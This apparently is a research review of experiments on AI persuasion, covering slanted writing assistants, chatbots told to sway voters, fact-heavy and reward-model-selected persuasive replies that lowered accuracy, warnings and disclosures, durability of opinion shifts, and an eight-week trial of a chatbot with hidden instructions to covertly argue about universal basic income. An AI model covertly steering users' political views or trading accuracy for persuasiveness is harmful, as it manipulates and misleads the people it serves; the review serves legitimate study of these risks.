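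Bhat and colleagues' analysis may explain how an assistant can affect what people write even if they reject its wording. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. Based on how long writers in the control group paused, suggestions would have been on screen for only about 72 seconds. The researchers infer that writers who saw suggestions spent at least the difference, around 40 seconds, evaluating them. In interviews, participants watched replays of their sessions and said the suggestions had interrupted them while they were still working out what to say. They then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought about the question. One participant, P15, had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

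The researchers sorted the text into 20 topics, such as addiction and loneliness. The odds that a person wrote about a topic in their own words were 1.65 times as high if the assistant had suggested something on it. So Ana could reject the sentence about schools and still write her own paragraph about school budgets.

However, the assistant continues whatever the writer has just typed, so someone already writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Some of the association must therefore come from the writer's text shaping the suggestions. The comparison between randomised groups is safer. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, although this counts suggested text they accepted as well as text they wrote themselves. People can also write about a suggested topic without agreeing with the suggestion,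 and two of those interviewed took up a suggested subject to argue against it. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal", and most of it reuses the 2023 data, so it isn't an independent replication.

Convenience seems to affect which suggestions people accept more than what they come to think. The evidence suggests that writing an argument has some effect on people's opinions, but it doesn't clearly separate that effect from the effect of reading the argument attentively.

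Self-persuasion could also work in several ways, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to tell them apart. Ana may feel uncomfortable about having written something she doesn't believe, and change her opinion to match. She may not have had a firm opinion and may infer one from her letter. Or school budgets may be the first thing that comes to mind when she answers the survey question about the subsidy. In that case, her opinion would probably return to what it was over the following days as she remembered her reasons for supporting the club.

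### Why warnings failed

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in their views.

Warnings have worked in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants make medical decisions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Emphasising the AI's risk of error, rather than its accuracy, made people less likely to follow its incorrect suggestions or pick up its bias. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 149 participants a chart of the values an AI supposedly held. On average, seeing the chart reduced the share of the final essay that came from the AI by 20%.

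These results are compatible with the failure of warnings on political issues. A medical suggestion can be wrong, so a person who has been warned can look for the mistake. An argument against the death penalty can be accurate but only one of many the assistant could have offered, and a warning doesn't supply the others. Gao and colleagues also measured how much AI text people used, not what they thought afterwards. If opinions shift even among people who accept none of the suggestions, using less of the text may offer little protection.

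The timing of a warning may also matter, and Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether one has to appear alongside each suggestion. In Epstein and colleagues' search experiment, adding a label to every result reduced the effect more than a banner alone did, but nobody appears to have tried this with a writing assistant.

### Assistants without an added slant

These experiments used deliberately one-sided assistants. Jakesch and colleagues point out that commercial assistants will usually have less definite opinions. They also had trouble keeping GPT-3 on one side, which suggests that an ordinary assistant will often adopt the writer's view. But people use commercial assistants many times, and millions may use the same one.

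Two studies found that assistants without an added slant change the opinions people express, but in different directions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Essays by heavy users were neutral nearly 70% more often. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with little to say about money may have used it most.

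In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the person's rating, notes or paragraph. Readers judged the writers to be more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100, when they saw the AI version. In the essays about money, models made people sound more neutral. The results probably differ because the models in this study knew which side to argue.

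The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. In a follow-up, a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI version or preferred it. Other readers found the AI versions slightly more persuasive (by 1.4 points), so an assistant could influence people who never use it.

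Neither study tested whether the writers' own opinions changed, which would require giving people a commercial assistant with its default settings and surveying them afterwards. There is also no evidence on how long the shifts caused by one-sided assistants last. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they had caused was probably temporary. Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed people weeks before the writing task but measured only short-term effects after it.

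## Chatbots instructed to persuade voters

A chatbot can openly argue for one side of an issue in conversation, whereas the writing assistants influenced people as they wrote their own text. Researchers have tested such chatbots on voters during election campaigns, and the effects immediately after the conversation are among the largest in the research on recommenders and language models.

### Three national elections

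Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments around the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100. For Americans, 0 meant Kamala Harris and 100 meant Donald Trump. Participants then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, after which they rated their preference again.

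Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that the American conversations consisted of three rounds of messages and that the chatbot was told to be respectful, use facts and tailor its arguments to the participant's political preferences. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

The election experiments had no group that skipped the conversation, so the main result is the gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots.

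| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups (points, 95% interval) | Gap when chatbots could not use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 |

The gap combines shifts toward both candidates. In Canada, one chatbot moved people 4.6 points toward Mark Carney and the other moved people 5.2 points toward Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, each chatbot moved people about 5.2 points toward its candidate.

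The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports larger shifts among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate, of up to 10 points in Canada and Poland and almost four points among Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot. The averages may be lower because people who already supported the chatbot's candidate had little room to move and hardly changed.

The effect was probably smaller in the United States because opinions there were firmer. A statistical model that relied mainly on people's earlier ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in their later ones in the United States, but only 79% in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most people had probably thought about less than they had about Trump. Among the 193 participants without strong views, the two chatbots' groups differed by 23 points.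 Slanted rankings in the Kadoodle experiments similarly moved people more when they knew little about the candidates.

The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author, told the news agency AFP that "roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland switched". That figure again seems to be the gap between the groups. The share of Canadians who would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 5 to 7 percentage points from before the conversation to after it. In the United States, the rise was about 2 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

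Barring chatbots from using facts and evidence cut the gap by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. Without facts, the chatbot promoting the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki moved his supporters about 3 points toward his opponent. Stopping the Polish chatbots from personalising their arguments made no clear difference.

These results also help rule out demand effects as the main explanation. Participants could see which candidate the chatbot was promoting whether or not it used facts, so people who were only being polite should have changed their answers by about as much in both cases. But politeness could still account for much of the effect that remained without facts, and perhaps for much of the 2.9-point gap in the United States.

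### Model size, training and facts

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the study's effects measure persuasion in one direction only, unlike the gaps in the election experiments.

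Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by about 10.5 points, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them by 6.9. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but its sample was much smaller.

The table shows how much various changes to the chatbot added to its effect. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

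| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 10.6 | +1.6 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 7.3 | +0.3* |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | +2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, leading companies' models | 9.8 | +0.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 8.5 | +0.4 |
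| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.3 |

The figure for computing power is a prediction for models larger than those of early 2025. Each tenfold increase adds the same amount, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points. But size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness among the leading companies' own models. Two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, presumably because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage of training.

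Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. They found that this raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A group without much money or computing power could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

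Personalisation had less effect than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes details such as age and party. No method of using this information added more than 1 point.

Instructing the chatbot to use facts was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, and each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims when instructed to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. By this estimate, 15 extra claims would add 4.5 points. However, the researchers did not vary the number of claims independently of the replies' other qualities, so part of the association could come from those qualities, such as sounding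 more expert.

### The cost in accuracy

Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were more accurate than not. But the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting persuasive replies also lowered the open models' accuracy, though only by about 2 percentage points.

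Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained about one inaccurate claim.

The errors may be a side effect of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive.

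According to Vargiu and Nai, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates in the election experiments made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to stick to facts.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) directly compared chatbots with campaign advertisements, which neither of the previous two studies included. It reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, some people watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the question with a chatbot that argued the same side, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

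The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. The same team had earlier found no significant difference between advertisements and an older model, Claude 3.5.

These percentages aren't comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' points. Someone who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts as a new supporter in these percentages, but has moved only 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

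The chatbot also had more time to argue, typically writing 614 words over seven turns. The experiment shows that a conversation persuades more than a short video, but not that a chatbot would persuade more than a canvasser or a longer video. The comparison on a second issue, the minimum wage, is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead used a result from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples, and again found a larger effect for the chatbots (13.6 percentage points compared with 5.9).

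Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least. Effects were larger when chatbots argued for the liberal position, but the researchers can't tell whether this is due to the models, the participants or the two issues.

### Do more facts always help?

Chen and colleagues gave some chatbots the fact-heavy instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues had used and told others simply to persuade. They found no overall advantage for the fact-heavy instructions. In their second experiment, those instructions raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but lowered the effect of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0.

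They suggest two explanations. The first is that the studies tested different models, which may respond differently to the same instructions. The second is that Lin and colleagues removed facts rather than adding them, and a model that can't use facts may become worse at conversation in general. This can't explain the disagreement with Hackenburg and colleagues, who added facts too.

Facts may also help only up to a point. A chatbot that gives no evidence is unconvincing, but one that already gives some may gain little from adding more. The choice of issues could also matter, because people have already heard many of the arguments about immigration and the minimum wage, while Hackenburg and colleagues' 707 issues probably included many less familiar ones. This difference in familiarity might explain a smaller average benefit, but not why the instructions helped Claude and hurt GPT-5 on the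 same two issues.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion techniques. People changed their minds more in conversations with more calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, and GPT-5 used these unusually often when it had no instructions about facts. Citing sources and numbers was not clearly associated with persuasion. But a chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the user has already started to agree, so these ratings can't show which techniques work.

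### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions, since someone who agrees with a chatbot in a survey may not act on it. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and the two experiments involved 14,779 British adults. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

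The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus payment.

The chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most people to sign. In the second experiment, fact-heavy instructions were among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures let the model combine all the others and increased signing by 23.7 points. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation is still possible. For the first experiment, a standard calculation gives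 a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5.

The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but they raised signing mainly among people who did. Similarly, in the American election experiment, chatbots mostly changed the preferences of the other candidate's supporters, but they made supporters of the candidate they promoted say they were more likely to vote. Someone who has always opposed nuclear weapons may sign a petition because a chatbot asked her to, so a signature is better evidence that a chatbot can influence behaviour than that it has changed what someone wants.

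### Warnings and disclosures

Several experiments tested whether knowing more about a chatbot helps people resist its arguments. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy.

| What participants saw | Average change of opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label reading "AI-generated" | 13.1 |
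| The label and the chatbot's persuasive instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because 98% to 99% of people in every group could tell they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI, but not to disclose the chatbot's instructions. The researchers chose issues on which earlier chatbots were especially persuasive, so the effect without a disclosure is larger than it would be for a typical issue.

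A general warning can also make chatbots less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. They estimate that warnings reduced the change in opinions by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%), and found no significant loss of trust in AI. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

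The warnings reduced persuasion by an average of only about 2 points out of 100. A demand effect could plausibly explain such a small difference, because people warned about manipulation may guess that the researchers want them to resist. However, the warnings may have reduced actual persuasion by more than 48%. The chatbots nearly always argued against the participant's initial view, and people with extreme answers tend to give slightly more moderate ones when asked again. A warning could not have prevented any of the measured change that came from this tendency.

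Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on a question such as whether rent control makes housing more affordable. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. This warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

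People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued back more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found more counterarguing among people who had read the chatbot's instructions. This may help explain why warnings failed with the writing assistants, since people in a conversation could challenge the chatbot, while people writing an essay had their own text to finish.

### What paid conversations can't show

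Most people in these experiments would probably never have started a political conversation with a persuasive chatbot if researchers hadn't paid them to. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion relies on such enforced exposure. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), Rand thinks it is hard to get people to engage at all.

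Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' large study could have stopped after two exchanges without losing pay, but they averaged seven. This suggests that people who start such a conversation often find it interesting, but not that they would start one without being paid.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot shifts the people who talk to it by 5 points, as in Canada, but only 2% of voters talk to it. The average shift across all voters is then 0.1 points. The effect could be even smaller if most of the people who choose to talk to it already support the candidate.

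Research on advertisements suggests that persuasion could be much weaker in a campaign than in a survey. In Chen and colleagues' survey, a single advertisement raised support for a policy on tuition fees by 13.5 percentage points, but Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one point. This is partly because votes are harder to change than answers about tuition fees. Still, a chatbot that outperforms an advertisement in a survey may have only a small effect on an election. Cost may not be what limits campaigns' use of chatbots. In *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, Hedrih (2026) reports an estimate that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but notes that traditional methods are currently easier to scale up.

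People also use chatbots mostly for things other than politics. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert political instructions had far less effect during everyday use. The results above all come from surveys taken immediately after the conversation, although some of the same studies surveyed people again weeks later.

In a real campaign, both sides could use chatbots. The two Canadian chatbots moved people about equally far in opposite directions, so if they had reached similar groups of voters, their effects on the overall result would have mostly cancelled out. A chatbot would matter more if only one side had one, or if one side's chatbot was much better at getting people to talk to it.

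## How long opinions stay changed after a conversation with a chatbot

If a chatbot shifts a voter's opinion by five points in September but the opinion shifts back before election day, the conversation has little effect on the vote. Some researchers have therefore surveyed people again days or weeks after the conversation. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains at the later survey.

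### Calculating retention

In a side experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with a chatbot in July 2026. They randomly assigned people to a version with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health or a version with instructions to give a balanced account. In a survey around the same time, people assigned to the one-sided version were 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than those assigned to the balanced version. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 SD.

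0.101 ÷ 0.168 = 0.60

About 60% of the effect therefore remained after three weeks. The difference was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD in surveys taken five to eight weeks after the first. After nine weeks it was 0.027 SD, which chance could easily explain. An effect that halved every four weeks would produce roughly these numbers.

The 60% figure is very uncertain because it is one noisy estimate divided by another. A rough calculation from the paper's standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 20% to 97%. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the experiment.

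Dropout can also distort estimates of retention. Suppose a chatbot moves 100 people's opinions by 10 points. A month later, 80 answer a survey, and their opinions are still 5 points from where they started, so retention among them is 50%. If the other 20 have gone back to their original opinions, the true average is 4 points and retention is 40%. Dropout is a worse problem when it differs between the groups, because the groups are then no longer comparable. In the social media experiment, only 52% to 66% of people answered each survey, but the rates were nearly the same in both groups.

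People may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent. If someone repeats the "60" she gave after the conversation, the effect looks more durable than it is, and if she repeats her answer from before the conversation, it looks less durable. Presenting the follow-up as an unrelated study, as Kim and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

### Conspiracy theories

The idea that chatbots can durably change minds comes mainly from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Many psychologists thought that evidence does little to change belief in conspiracy theories, because people hold these beliefs to meet psychological needs. Costello and colleagues suspected that the evidence in earlier studies had not been good or specific enough.

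Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, responding to the evidence each person had given. A control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated.

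The conversations reduced belief in the conspiracy theory discussed by about 20%, so someone who started at 80 would typically end up around 64. Belief fell even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in other conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed with the chatbot fell too. In the first of the two experiments, the effect was still present when the researchers surveyed people again after about 10 days and after two months. About 78% of each group completed the first follow-up, so unequal dropout is unlikely to explain the result at that point.

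In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about the paper's data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* said that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The original paper reported 2,190 participants. In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 participants in the main analyses. The corrected data still supported both the 20% reduction and the two-month result.

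Other experiments have found the same immediate effect. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), belief fell by 10.9 points in one experiment and 14.6 in another, compared with 1.4 points in a control group. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), belief in election fraud fell among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed such claims. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can also counter theories that are still emerging. Members of the original team worked on several of these studies, but the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

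Velez and colleagues cite a November 2026 review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, which is updated as new trials appear. Its pooled estimate from nine trials is that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD. The effects in the original two experiments were much larger, at 0.79 and 1.15 SD, but part of this gap may come from which SD is used as the unit. These studies usually include only people who rate their belief at 50 or more, so the initial ratings are close together. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, the SD of the ratings was about 16 points before the conversation and 25 afterwards, so a fall of 13 points is 0.8 SD by the first measure and 0.5 SD by the second.

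There is less evidence on how long the effect lasts than on its average size, which is what the pooled figure measures. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, in which a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced their belief. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* calls the reduction durable. The *Just the Facts* experiments measured belief only straight after the conversation.

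### Policies and candidates

Changes in political opinions have faded more clearly. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed some of their British participants one month after they talked with GPT-4o. The conversations had moved opinions by about 9 points, and 36% to 42% of that effect (between 3 and 4 points) remained.

Lin and colleagues recontacted their American participants more than a month after the conversation about Harris and Trump. They estimated retention by comparing each person's change at the follow-up with the same person's change straight after the conversation:

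later change = *b₀* + *b₁* × immediate change + *b₂* × initial rating

The retention, *b₁*, was 0.34, so if the chatbot moved Ana 10 points toward Harris, about 3.4 of those points would remain on average. About 16% of participants did not return. When the researchers assumed that these people had gone fully back to their initial ratings, retention fell to 0.25.

A more direct method is to compare the two randomised groups again at the follow-up. By then, the gap between them had shrunk to 26% of its original size, or about three-quarters of a point, and could be due to chance.

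The researchers prefer the first method because it is more precise. In their simulations, it detected a remaining effect 85% of the time, while the direct comparison did so only 41% of the time. But the first method doesn't rely on random assignment, since nobody assigned people to change their minds by a certain amount. If Ana changed her mind for her own reasons while typing, the method would count that change as the chatbot's effect. Lin and colleagues reasonably reply that little else could affect someone's opinion during a conversation of about eight minutes. The two methods also give similar answers here.

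Their results on voting intentions show how noisy follow-ups can be. Straight after the conversation, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.06 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. At the follow-up, the gap was 2.97 points. The equivalent gap for Trump fell from 2.22 points to 0.04. So 97% of the gap remained for one candidate and 2% for the other, even though both figures come from the same conversations. Chance is a more likely explanation than a real difference of that size.

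Another experiment measured how confident people were in their opinions. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4, which was instructed to strengthen their views on issues such as housing and immigration, to weaken them, or to discuss something non-political. The political conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days. There was no evidence that the chatbot could make people more confident. People can lose confidence without changing sides, as Ana would if she still supported a subsidy for the jazz club but was less sure about it.

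| Issue | Delay | Immediate effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | Belief about 20% lower | Effect still present |
| Harris or Trump | Over a month | 2.9 points between opposing chatbots | 34% (25% if dropouts kept nothing) |
| British policy issues | 1 month | About 9 points | 36% to 42% |
| Social media and mental health | 3 weeks | 0.168 SD | 60% |
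| Social media and mental health | 9 weeks | 0.168 SD | 16%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Confidence in political views | Up to 21 days | Less confidence | Effect still present |

### Why some changes may last longer

Some of the differences in the table come from how long each study waited to follow up. If the social media effect halved every four weeks, retention after a month would be just under 50%, not far above the figures for British policies and American candidates. All of these estimates are so uncertain that the effects in the three studies could easily have faded at the same underlying rate.

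The conspiracy result fits this pattern less well. After about two months, the effect on conspiracy beliefs remained, but the effect on views of social media had almost disappeared.

One possible reason is that a conspiracy theory is a factual belief. Someone who thinks a photograph proves that the moon landing was fake may learn that the shadows in it have an ordinary explanation. She then loses a reason for her belief, and won't regain it unless she forgets the explanation or finds new evidence. A voter's preference for a candidate depends on many things, including party loyalty and how much she likes the person, so she may return to her earlier preference once she stops thinking about the chatbot's arguments.

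*Just the Facts* supports the first half of this account. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. Other changes, such as presenting the conversation as a debate or telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, made no detectable difference. But facts were also important in Lin and colleagues' experiments in Canada and Poland, so relying on facts doesn't by itself distinguish changing beliefs about conspiracy theories from changing opinions of candidates.

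In the social media experiment, the one-sided chatbot made people less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.187 SD at first and 0.105 SD eight weeks later. It also made them slightly more likely to agree that social media does more good than harm for mental health, by 0.072 SD, but this effect had disappeared after eight weeks. This is only weak evidence that changes in factual beliefs last longer than changes in overall judgements, since the second effect was small to begin with and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04 SD.

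Competing messages could also explain the difference. An American who moves toward Harris during a campaign will soon see advertisements for Trump, but someone who gives up a conspiracy theory about the moon landing may hear little more about it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that chatbots could increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it, and that a later correction reversed the increase.

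But competing messages can't easily explain why changes in opinion on British policy issues faded about as much as changes in preference between Harris and Trump. The British study covered a wide range of issues, and few of them can have attracted as many competing messages as a presidential election. Conspiracy believers may also hear messages that contradict the chatbot, from friends who share their belief. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, the chatbot still reduced belief by about 7 points among the people whose friends and family agreed with them most. The researchers didn't survey these people again, so we don't know whether their friends later changed their minds back.

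A third explanation is that people retain more when they think harder about the arguments. In the conspiracy experiments, participants wrote out their evidence, and the chatbot answered it point by point. This probably made them think about their own reasons more than a general discussion would have. The conspiracy conversations weren't obviously longer than the political ones, though. The American election conversations also had three rounds, and the British ones averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

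*Just the Facts* also tested a single tailored message in place of the conversation. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's immediate effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. If engagement mainly makes the effect last longer, the message could work about as well at first but fade faster. Testing this would require another survey some weeks later.

Of the three explanations, the one based on factual beliefs seems to fit the results best, but none of the experiments was designed to compare them. A good test would randomly assign people to discuss either a factual claim or a candidate with the same chatbot for the same length of time, and survey everyone on the same dates.

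### Beyond two months

The longest follow-ups in these studies came about two months after the conversation, so extrapolating to a year is risky. If a 10-point effect halved every four weeks, only about a thousandth of a point would remain after a year. But fading could also slow or stop. If people quickly forgot most of the arguments but permanently accepted one or two, the effect might fall to 3.5 points in the first month and stay there. A study with a single follow-up can't distinguish these two cases. The social media experiment had six follow-ups, but its estimates for the later weeks are too imprecise to rule out a small permanent effect.

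Studying how long people keep believing false claims from a chatbot would be particularly hard, because researchers have an ethical duty to correct them soon afterwards. We also have little evidence on whether a second conversation could restore an effect that had faded, or whether people retain more from conversations they started themselves.

At the end of their main trial, Velez and colleagues gave some participants a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, which moved opinions by 0.36 SD. They had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later, which would have helped show whether the change lasted, but they cancelled the survey because eight weeks of covert persuasion had had so little effect.

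## Weeks of everyday chatbot use

The main trial in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested whether a chatbot with a hidden political goal could change people's opinions when they chose what to ask it.

### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, file uploads and a voice mode. They emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to invite them to use it. Participants used the service for four weeks before the experiment began, so that they would know and trust it.

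In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 kept using the ordinary chatbot. The covert group of 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's own view on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The chatbot had to be brief, raise UBI at most once per conversation and do so only when it fitted naturally. The overt group of 632 used the ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

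Suppose Ana opposes UBI and asks the covert chatbot to help with her household budget. It might help and then add that a guaranteed monthly payment would make budgets like hers less precarious.

The researchers chose UBI partly because few Americans have firm views on it, which should make their opinions easier to change. It is also relevant to many everyday questions about jobs, bills and automation. And AI companies have a plausible reason to promote it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. A non-profit chaired by Sam Altman has studied the effects of such payments.

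In the final survey, participants used five-point scales to answer three questions, including whether they supported payments of about $1,500 a month to all adults. They answered before and after a conversation, which was about universal basic income for the overt group and about autumn for everyone else. About 81% of each group took the survey.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
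|---|---|---|
| Change of opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is about a tenth of the overt one and barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers also asked one of the questions in seven weekly surveys. They detected no effect in any of them and saw no clear sign that an effect was building up.

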